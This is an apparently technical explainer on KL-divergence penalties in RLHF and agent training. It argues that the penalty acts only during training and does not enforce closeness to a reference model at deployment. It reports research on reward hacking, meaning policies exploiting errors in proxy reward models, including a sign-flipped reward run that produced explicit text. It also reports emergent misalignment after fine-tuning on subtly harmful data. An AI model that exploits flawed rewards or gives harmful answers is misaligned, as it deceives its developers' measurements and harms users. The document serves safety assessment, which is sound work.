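# KL regularization in training and what it does not enforce in deployed AI agents

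## What the KL penalty is and when it stops acting

A KL penalty is a term that developers add to a language model's training objective to discourage the model from drifting far from an earlier version of itself. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty influences the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, only during training, but people often cite it as a reason to trust the finished model.

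A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial and reward, treats such a model as a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token or action in a given context.

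In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with supervised learning. Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers, and the team trained another network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to raise the scores. Each episode was one prompt and one response.

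The score in the last step is a *proxy reward*, meaning that it only approximates what the developers want. In a cross-check by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the preferences of labelers whose data they had not been trained on. A policy trained to raise the score will find answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) includes samples from a model trained with a reward for positive sentiment and no KL penalty. The model continued a passage of fiction with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

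Ouyang and colleagues penalized the policy at every token for diverging from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the supervised model they had started from.

### KL divergence and the penalized objective

For a prompt x and possible outputs y, write π for the policy and ref for the reference model. The divergence is

KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) )

with the sum running over all outputs. In words, it is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.

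Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can follow some prompt. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Token A is now 1.2 times as likely as before, and the log of 1.2 is 0.182. Token B is 0.8 times as likely, and the log of 0.8 is −0.223. The KL divergence is the average of these logs, weighted by the trained policy's probabilities, which is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.02 nats.

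The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. If the reference model assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the policy assigns them 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.51 nats when averaged over the policy's outputs and 0.37 when averaged over the reference model's. RLHF normally averages over the policy's outputs, which is called the reverse KL. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this makes the penalty large where the policy puts substantial probability on outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability. An output that the policy has almost stopped producing adds almost nothing to the penalty.

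The training objective is then

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts from the training set and over the policy's answers to them, and the coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. In theory the policy that maximizes this expression is the reference model's distribution, reweighted towards high-reward outputs.

### Penalty and constraint

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes β as the parameter that "prices" movement away from the reference distribution. A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty for that movement.

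In the earlier two-token example, suppose A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and β is 0.1. If the policy keeps both probabilities at 0.5, the objective is 0.5. If it moves to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the objective is 0.6 minus a penalty of 0.002. If it always produces A, the divergence is 0.69 nats and the penalty is 0.069, which leaves 0.931. Training therefore pushes the policy nearly all the way to A. A *constraint* of 0.02 nats would have stopped it at about 0.6, regardless of the reward for going further. A larger β restrains the policy more (at β = 10, the best probability for A is only about 0.52), but multiplying the reward by 100 brings the policy back to near-certainty. The restraint depends on the size of the reward relative to β, so a reader can learn very little from β alone.

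Developers also choose values of β that leave room for divergence from the reference model. For summarizing news articles, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 and scaled the reward so that its standard deviation over the reference model's outputs was 1. The penalty for ten nats of divergence was therefore equal to one standard deviation of reward. For summarizing Reddit posts they set β to 0.03, which reduced the penalty for the same divergence to 0.3 standard deviations.

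They also found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished with "quite different" divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence, such as 10 nats for the sentiment task, and used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. This comes closer to a limit than a fixed β does, but it only steers an average towards a target, and only during training. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, current practice has mostly gone back to a small fixed β or to none.

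Some reinforcement learning methods impose a hard constraint on KL divergence. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) requires each update to keep the divergence between the old and new policies below a fixed number. The theory behind the method calls for that bound in every state the system might meet, but the practical algorithm bounds only the average over states, so even this hard constraint does not directly limit the divergence in individual states. According to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the largest divergence is several orders of magnitude above the enforced average.

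### The fixed reference and the previous policy

That last method limits how far the model moves from one update to the next, which differs from limiting its distance from a fixed reference model. The two are easy to confuse because proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most widely known algorithm for RLHF, has a built-in limit on step size.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that starts each round by collecting samples from the current policy. As the weights change, the algorithm tracks the ratio of each sampled action's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that would improve the objective, moving it further brings no more improvement. This removes the incentive for further movement but does not prevent it. At the end of the round, the new policy replaces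 the old one, and the next round measures ratios against the new policy.

The band therefore moves with the policy. If a token's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of twenty rounds, the token ends up 38 times as likely as at the start, even though every step stayed inside the band. A token that the reference model produces once in a hundred times would then appear 38 times in a hundred. Only a term that compares the policy with the original model would measure this change. The step limit is meant to keep training stable. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with the band and −0.39 with neither band nor penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO and added the penalty towards the frozen supervised model.

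Researchers do not use separate terms for keeping a policy close to a reference model and keeping it close to its own recent version. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) uses "KL penalty" for a penalty towards the policy that generated the latest samples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, allow the "reference policy" to be either the previous iteration or a fixed earlier model. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a popular training library, describes PPO-style clipping as keeping updates close to "the reference policy", though the ratio in PPO compares the new policy with the old one. Below, *KL penalty* always means the penalty towards a reference model, usually frozen.

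Some training runs have no KL penalty. In TRL's version of GRPO, a relative of PPO often used to train reasoning, β defaults to 0.0. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed the penalty from its recipe for tool-using agents to speed up improvement. He also reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes for such agents, from K2 to K3, have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. His own group, training a terminal agent named TMax, found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and settled on zero.

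### One training step and one deployment step

Where there is a penalty, a single training step in the style of Ouyang and colleagues goes roughly as follows.

1. The policy samples an answer to a prompt from the training set.
2. The reward model scores the answer.
3. The software runs the reference model over the same tokens and reads off the probability that it gives to each. The reference model generates nothing itself.
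4. For each token, the software subtracts the reference model's log probability from the policy's, multiplies the difference by β and deducts the result from the reward.
5. The optimizer changes the policy's weights, so that answers with a high net reward become more likely.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to every token. The penalty on an individual token can be negative. In the two-token example with β at 0.1, sampling A lowers the reward by 0.018 and sampling B raises it by 0.022, and only the average over many samples comes to β times the divergence. Other algorithms put the penalty directly into the loss function instead of the reward, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Either way, the training software needs both the policy and the reference model. When β is zero, it can leave out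 the reference model, which reduces memory use and increases speed, according to Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, the guide to another training library.

A deployment step is shorter.

1. The software loads the policy's weights, once, and passes the model the text so far.
2. The model computes a probability for each possible next token.
3. The software picks a token, appends it and returns to the model with the longer text.

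Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs* describes text generation as calling a model repeatedly with its own generated outputs. This loop normally contains no reference model, β or KL penalty, so if the developer deleted every copy of the reference model after release, the deployed model's output probabilities would stay the same. The penalty still affects outputs through its influence on the weights during training, which may be considerable. A developer can also compare or limit outputs at run time, but that requires separate software that someone has to decide to run.

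The third item in the deployment list involves a further choice, because there is more than one way to pick a token. The documentation page *Generation strategies* distinguishes sampling, which draws at random according to the model's probabilities, from greedy search, which always takes the most likely token. Under sampling, the earlier policy that gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 diverges from the reference model's 0.5 and 0.5 by about 0.02 nats. Under greedy search, the same weights produce A every time, so the effective probabilities become 1 and 0. An operator can make this switch in one line of code, and in this example it raises the divergence from the same reference distribution more than thirtyfold, to the natural log of 2, or about 0.69 nats.

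The divergence under greedy search does not make it more dangerous, because divergence does not measure harm. But the figure of 0.02 nats depends on both the weights and the rule for sampling from them. Ziegler and colleagues wanted less random text than the pretrained model gives by default, so they built a lower sampling temperature (a setting that concentrates probability on the more likely tokens) into the initial model before reinforcement learning began. The penalty therefore compared the distributions they meant to sample from. Anyone who later runs such a model at another temperature is sampling from a distribution that the penalty did not measure.

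### The inference from training to use

A KL penalty discourages a model from diverging from the reference model during training, but it does not guarantee that the deployed system will stay close to that reference model.

Research papers often describe the KL penalty in language that suggests a hard limit. Ziegler and colleagues call theirs a "KL constraint" that "forces" the policy to stay close to the original model, although their formula is a penalty. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) presents the penalized objective as a "constrained optimization problem". *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) describes the regularization as a way to "ensure" that the policy does not deviate excessively. Specialists read such phrases as shorthand for a term in an equation, but they can look like guarantees when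 copied into a safety document.

A model that stays near its reference does not necessarily behave well. Runs without the KL penalty can end in gibberish and runs with it usually do not, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists "preventing reward hacking" among the penalty's purposes, meaning that it stops the policy from exploiting errors in the reward. But in one run by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still pulled the model towards natural language throughout. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run had finished.

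A model's weights do not change by themselves after training, so a measurement of its divergence from the reference model still holds in deployment for the same prompts and sampling rule. If the prompts or the sampling rule change, nothing in the deployment loop keeps the divergence at its measured value.

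## Reading the training record: what exactly was penalized

Two developers can both report training "with KL regularization" even if one penalized every token for diverging from the original model and the other used a term that had no effect on average. To find out what a run penalized, an assessor needs its objective function, hyperparameters and, ideally, configuration file. The answer to the first question below may make the others unnecessary.

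1. *Was there a KL term at all?* If β was zero, a claim about the penalty has nothing to rest on. The software may not have loaded a reference model either, in which case the logs contain no divergence from it.
2. *Did the term enter the reward or the loss?* The same formula can work as intended in one place and do nothing, or destabilize training, in the other.
3. *What was β, and did it vary?* The assessor also needs the scale of the reward and, if a controller or schedule adjusted β, the range of its values. The letter can also mislead. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, use β for the KL coefficient and again for the strength of a penalty on unnecessary tool calls.
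4. *Which model was the reference, and did it change during training?* Zhang and colleagues replace the reference periodically so that the policy can move well away from the initial checkpoint. A small divergence from the latest reference then reveals little about the distance from the first.
5. *Which tokens counted?* An agent's rollout mixes the model's own tokens with tool results, which developers usually mask out. Some masks go further. Chen and colleagues exclude the search queries and code in tool calls from the tokens they train on, and a KL term under the same mask would skip the very tokens that act on the outside world.
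6. *Which estimator did the software use?* The choice affects both the divergence in the logs and the direction in which the penalty pushes the weights.
7. *Did the software average over tokens or add up over each rollout?* Suppose a batch contains a rollout of 100 tokens at 0.01 nats per token and another of 10,000 tokens at 0.05. Averaging within each rollout first gives 0.03 nats, pooling all the tokens gives 0.05, and averaging the two rollout totals gives about 250.
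8. *On which prompts did anyone measure the divergence, and what was its final value?* β describes an incentive, and only a measurement shows the result. The "kl" figure in the logs of Hugging Face's GRPO trainer, for example, is an average over the completions sampled in training. It covers the training prompts and no others.

### Recipes and library defaults

Many recent runs fail at question 1. DAPO, an open training recipe from 2025, has no KL term. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues say it was left out to allow freer exploration and use less memory (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025). Wu, Sun and colleagues followed DAPO and removed the penalty when they trained travel-planning agents of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, 2026). Wang, Wang and colleagues call leaving it out common practice for agents that research questions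 on the web (*Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces*, 2026). The GLM-5 and Kimi recipes that Lambert describes fit the same pattern.

Some recent recipes keep the KL penalty. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that DAPO and Dr. GRPO, a revised GRPO, gain from dropping it, and attribute this to those methods' plentiful supply of fresh data. Their own agent trained repeatedly on the same 90 tasks, so they kept the penalty to stop its behavior from narrowing. Shah and colleagues ran Dr. GRPO itself with a KL term, at β = 0.005, so readers cannot answer question 1 from an algorithm's name. They found that the term could stabilize asynchronous training, in which the samples come from an older version of the policy.

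The name of a training library isn't enough to establish whether a run used a KL penalty. GRPO as first published has a KL term, but TRL leaves it out by default by setting its coefficient, β, to zero. Hugging Face cites Open-Reasoner-Zero among other studies for this choice. TRL's example settings for particular papers use a β of 0.001 for a stage modelled on DeepSeek-R1 and 0.0 for a GRPO variant called GSPO. Unsloth also defaults to 0.0. Both Pu's and Shah's teams used verl, whose manual, *Config Explanation*, lists the KL loss as off by default, with a coefficient of 0.001 and a comment that GRPO needs the loss on. The library has a separate switch for putting the KL term in the reward, and according to an older edition of the manual, turning on the loss term turns off the reward term. Anyone who checks only one of the switches may miss the penalty. Shah and colleagues add that Prime-RL,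 which they used for asynchronous training, seems to have removed its KL loss entirely.

A paper's equations can leave it unclear whether training included a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues include a KL term in their general agent-training objective, but not in the objective for their own method. A reader would have to check the configuration file or the code to find out whether they used one.

Closed labs seldom publish enough to answer any of these questions. System cards from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic typically mention reinforcement learning without giving a β, a reference model, an estimator, a token mask or a final divergence. OpenAI described its penalty in the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, but that is weak evidence about a model trained four years later. Many open recipes omit the KL penalty, so an assessor has no good reason to assume that an undisclosed recipe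 includes it.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

An exact KL divergence over whole answers would require a sum over every possible answer, so training software estimates it from the tokens that the policy happens to sample. Let r be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Three estimators are in common use:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

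In the earlier two-token example (0.5 each under the reference model, 0.6 and 0.4 under the policy), the estimators take these values, in nats:

| Estimator | If the policy samples A | If it samples B | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 |
| k2 | 0.0166 | 0.0249 | 0.0199 |
| k3 | 0.0157 | 0.0269 | 0.0201 |

k1 and k3 match the true divergence on average, while k2 is slightly off. A single k1 value is nearly useless, because it is about ten times too large in one direction or the other. k3 is never negative and stays close to the right answer. The quantity r − 1 averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so adding it to k1 leaves the average alone and cancels most of the swing. This is why libraries call k3 the low-variance estimator.

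The low variance of k3 depends on the two models being close. Suppose training has moved the policy to 0.999 for A and 0.001 for B, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.69 nats. Each sampled A contributes 0.19 to k3, and each sampled B contributes 493. A batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing no B, in which case its k3 average is 0.19, just over a quarter of the true value. k1 would give 0.69 from the same batch. A low k3 reading from a small sample can therefore hide that the policy almost never produces an output that the reference model often produces.

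### The penalty that training applies

An accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an accurate penalty. Training needs the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, and a change in the weights affects the expected value of an estimator k in two ways:

gradient of the average of k = average of (∇k) + average of (k · ∇log π)

The first part is the change in k for a given output, and the second reflects the change in how often the policy produces each output. Putting the estimator in the loss captures only the first part, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step. Putting it in the reward captures only the second.

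*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that for k1 the first part is zero on average. In the two-token example, a small increase in the probability of A raises its log probability at a rate of 1/0.6 and lowers that of B at a rate of 1/0.4. The policy samples A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so the two effects cancel on average. A run with k1 in the loss has a KL term in its code, a β in its configuration and a plausible divergence in its logs, but the term only adds noise and does not, on average, pull the policy towards the reference model. When k1 is in the reward instead, it gives the correct gradient.

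With k3 in the loss, the form that GRPO made popular, there is a real pull, but it belongs to a different divergence. Tang and Munos show that it minimizes KL(ref ‖ π), the average over the reference model's outputs, when the intended penalty is KL(π ‖ ref). The two penalties lead to different policies. Take a token that the reference model produces once in a thousand times, give it a reward of 1 and everything else a reward of 0, and set β to 1. Under the intended penalty the best probability for that token is about 0.27%. With k3 in the loss it is about 3.2%, nearly twelve times as high. An assessor who is worried about a rare action that the reward happens to favor would want to know which of these the developers ran. (In the same setting k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient, although its own value is biased.)

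Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. With k1 in the loss, several runs were unstable, and with k3 in the reward, training partially or completely collapsed at every β they tried. Collapse is visible, but a penalty that is weaker than intended, or absent, can go unnoticed when the run is stable.

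Two further gaps matter more for agents than for single answers. Tang and Munos note that a loss computed token by token ignores the effect of each token on later ones. If an agent chooses to open a terminal, it may enter contexts in which the policy and the reference model differ widely, but the loss does not penalize the choice for leading there. The other gap appears when the samples come from an older version of the policy. Zhang and colleagues show that GRPO's KL term then lacks a weight that would correct for the mismatch. Shah and colleagues report that none of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient in that case.

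### CANOPY as a specimen record

Pu and colleagues call their method CANOPY, and they document it unusually well. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs Python code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications, and unit tests check the final state. For each of 90 training tasks the model made 32 attempts per step, over 90 steps. An attempt earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The record for the main run looks like this:

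| Question | Main AppWorld run |
|---|---|
| KL term | Present, in the loss |
| β | 0.0001 |
| Reference model | The base Qwen3-14B, fixed throughout |
| Tokens | The agent's own reasoning and code; environment output masked |
| Estimator | k3 |
| Averaging | One mean over all the agent's tokens in the batch |
| Conditions | 90 training tasks, up to 50 turns and about 32,000 response tokens, temperature 0.9 |
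| Final divergence from the base model | Not reported |

A claim that the agent stayed close to the base model would need the quantity in the last row. The logs do contain "ppo_kl", but it is exactly zero at every step because it compares the policy that generated the samples with the policy being updated, and in this run those were always the same. A reader who mistook it for the divergence from the base model would conclude that training had changed nothing, although the agent's score on the standard test tasks rose by about 50 points.

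β = 0.0001 is a very light penalty here. With k3 in the loss, the push against a sampled token that has become more likely than under the reference model is β(1 − r), which can never exceed β however far the token's probability has risen. The opposing push from the reward depends on how an attempt scored relative to the other 31 at the same task. If the group contains both successes and failures, the size of that push is at least 0.18, or 1,800 times the penalty's maximum. If all 32 attempts succeed or all fail, the reward gives no push and the penalty acts alone. Late in training nearly every attempt succeeded, which may explain how such a small coefficient had a visible effect.

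Pu and colleagues measured that effect by retraining without the KL term. The score on the standard test tasks fell from 79.5 to 72.5, and the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, ended at 0.038 instead of 0.217. They trained each variant only once and give no confidence level for the difference. They estimate evaluation noise at about half a point, but the variation between training runs is unknown. Another variant kept the KL term, with the same β, but used each batch of attempts for two updates instead of one. Its score fell to 62.1 and its entropy to 0.036, about as low as without the term.

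For the leaderboard, the team ran the trained model under conditions the KL penalty had never covered. They doubled the limit to 100 turns, raised the token budget to about 61,000, lowered the temperature to 0.6 and restricted which tokens the model could sample. One of the two test sets also includes applications that do not appear in training, and on that set the larger budget raised the average score from 54.6 to 66.1. Every KL value from training comes from rollouts within the smaller budget, and the extra turns give divergence more room to accumulate.

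The paper also describes a second run, which trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair software. The method has the same name, but β was 0.01, a hundred times the AppWorld value.

### Several stages, several reference models

CANOPY has a single reinforcement learning stage and a single reference model. Wang and colleagues trained their web-research agents in three stages. They began with a short stage of web-research training without a KL penalty. They then trained on questions about long documents with the penalty, using a frozen copy of the first stage's model as the reference. Finally, they returned to web-research training without the penalty until performance stopped improving.

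This agent's training included a KL penalty towards a frozen reference model, but the reference had already been through reinforcement learning, and the agent was free to move away from it in the last stage. Wang and colleagues added the penalty to preserve the agent's skill with tools, but they applied it in a stage that had no tools. The penalty compared the two models only on answers about long documents, so any protection for tool use was indirect.

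A penalty in every stage would not ensure that the final model stayed close to the original if each stage used the previous stage's result as its reference. Suppose the original model takes some action with probability 0.01, and three stages raise this to 0.05, then 0.2, then 0.5. The stages diverge from their own references by 0.04, 0.14 and 0.22 nats, which adds up to 0.40. The final model diverges from the original by 1.61 nats, four times that sum. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so the sum of the stages' divergences is not an upper bound on the total. Measuring the total requires sampling from the final model and scoring those samples under the original one.

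## What the penalty achieves by shaping the learned model

The KL penalty applies only during training, but the model keeps what it learned under the penalty. The argument for using the penalty in training starts with a formula for the policy it favors.

### The policy that the penalty favors

For a single prompt x, let r(x, y) be the reward for output y. The penalized objective is

Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) )

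The reward equals β times the log of exp(r/β), so both sums fit inside one logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / [ ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution over outputs if its values added up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), gives

π*(y | x) = ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

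Training cannot change the first term. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best possible policy. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) uses this identity to describe penalized reinforcement learning as minimizing the policy's divergence from π*.

Suppose a customer-service model gives a polite full reply with probability 0.6, a polite short reply with probability 0.3 and a rude reply with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for a polite reply and 0 for a rude one. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.5, the best policy gives the three replies probabilities of 0.657, 0.328 and 0.015. The rude reply becomes rare, and the full reply is still twice as likely as the short one. Without the penalty, a policy that always sends the short reply gets the maximum reward, so nothing in the objective preserves the full reply.

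Even a very small β settles such ties in favor of the policy closest to the reference model. As β approaches zero in this example, the probabilities approach 0.667, 0.333 and 0, which are the reference model's probabilities rescaled to exclude rude replies. This policy is 0.105 nats from the reference model, the smallest distance for any policy that never produces rude replies. The policy that always sends the short reply is 1.2 nats away.

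Real training only approximates π*. It stops after a limited number of steps, it covers only the training prompts, and a faulty estimator can push the weights towards a different optimum. The formula also bounds how likely any output can become, but only at the exact optimum.

### Training as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued in 2022 that the formula for π* is an instance of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the reference model supplies the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the fit to the evidence, and π* is the updated distribution. Training fits the policy to π* as closely as it can, which statisticians call variational inference.

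On this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. Scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds relative to it by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

In the Bayesian reading, the penalty has a principled purpose, which is to make the training target a whole distribution of answers. Without it, a policy can maximize reward by repeating a single top-scoring answer. This purpose makes most sense for a model meant to produce varied, natural text. An agent choosing a command should usually choose the best one, and a developer who wants variety can reward it directly. For agents, the argument for the penalty rests more on its practical effects. It keeps the policy exploring and slows the policy's departure from the kind of output that the reward model can score accurately.

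*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the related argument that the KL term may affect how a model generalizes. Fine-tuning might leave a model that still predicts text, as if conditioned on the text being highly rated, or it might produce a system that pursues a goal of its own. The two could behave alike on the training prompts and differently elsewhere. The Bayesian result gives some reason to hope for the first outcome, but it concerns output probabilities at the optimum, and two networks can compute the same probabilities on the training prompts in different ways.

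### When the reward is wrong

If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, π* overweights it too, just as a Bayesian update on bad evidence gives a bad result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how much a KL penalty helps with this problem.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues as a stand-in for human judgment, because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The study trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. It then trained policies with PPO to raise the proxy score, and tracked the gold score as the policies moved away from their starting point.

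The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed the curve

d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a were three times b, for instance, the gold score would peak at about 55 nats and return to its starting level at about 400.

Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the size of the penalty. The gold score, which represents the true reward, depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, with the same gold score that an unpenalized run had at that divergence. They therefore compared the penalty to early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence,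 but this only widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

They cautioned that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". PPO's own limit on step size also slows the growth of the divergence and seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why. Larger proxy models and more comparison data did improve the gold score.

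If the penalty works like early stopping, it helps when it stops the policy near the peak of the true reward. A developer with only a proxy reward cannot locate that peak. A low final divergence shows that the policy stayed close to the reference model, but not whether it stopped before or after the peak.

More recent experiments show that the penalty helps keep training stable. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with PPO on dialogue and on programming problems. Without a penalty, the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly as the divergence increased sharply. With a fixed KL penalty, training remained stable, but the reward levelled off early. In the CANOPY ablation, the run without the KL term also ended with a lower score.

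Ma and colleagues also replaced the penalty with a method in which the reference model made minimal corrections to the policy's answers, and the policy learned to imitate the corrected versions that earned a higher reward. The reward and the divergence both kept rising without a collapse. A model can therefore move a long way from its reference and remain coherent. The experiment tracked only the reward used in training, so it does not directly test what Gao and colleagues found about true reward. It does show one advantage of a penalty over manual early stopping, since nobody has to stop the run just before it collapses.

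### Forgetting earlier skills

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers often cite the KL penalty as protection against it.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models that stayed closer to the original usually forgot less. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with many different settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

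The small experiment also gave some evidence that staying closer to the original network reduces forgetting. The network had learned to sort digits into odd and even and to recognize items of clothing, and was then trained further on only the digits. Many sets of labels could teach the digit task perfectly, because any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labels required the smallest divergence from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, while supervised training on arbitrary correct labels caused more.

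However, none of the reinforcement learning runs in these experiments had a KL penalty. They stayed closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning did because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs. A model can only be rewarded for something it already produces with some probability, so its distribution shifts gradually. Supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards answers that it would almost never have given. (The divergence in this study was also an average over the original model's outputs, the reverse of the usual penalty.)

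Chen, Razin and colleagues tested the penalty directly by training Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured how much performance dropped on other tasks, including two safety datasets. Supervised fine-tuning on the puzzle raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on the other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. GRPO raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks.

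Chen, Razin and colleagues compared GRPO with the KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The two versions learned about the same amount and forgot about the same amount, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the team generated new training answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. The researchers therefore attribute the low rate of forgetting to training on the model's own data, not to the penalty. They also report that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

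This weakens the inference that a model trained with a KL penalty kept its earlier safety behavior, since a model trained without one may have kept it just as well. Scores on the relevant tests before and after training are much better evidence than the value of β.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

The clearest evidence that the penalty helps comes from supervised fine-tuning. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

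Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four domains. In some runs they added a KL penalty towards the original model, with a coefficient of 0.1. They then asked each model general questions and held-out questions from its training domain, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers judged misaligned.

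| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions by at least 90% in every domain. The training software computed the divergence only on the narrow training data, so the benefit extended to prompts the penalty had never covered. This is good evidence that a penalty can change a model's broader tendencies, although each figure comes from a single training run.

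The penalty was much less effective within the training domain. The model trained on bad medical advice still gave misaligned answers to more than a third of the medical questions. On general questions, it gave misaligned answers about twenty times as often as the original model, whose rate was only 0.08%.

The penalty could also block harmless learning. A KL term penalizes movement away from the reference whether the new behavior is useful or dangerous. Kaczér and colleagues built an algebra task in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0 or 1%. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. By mixing in 5% of carefully chosen safe examples, the team got slightly better protection on general questions without blocking the algebra.

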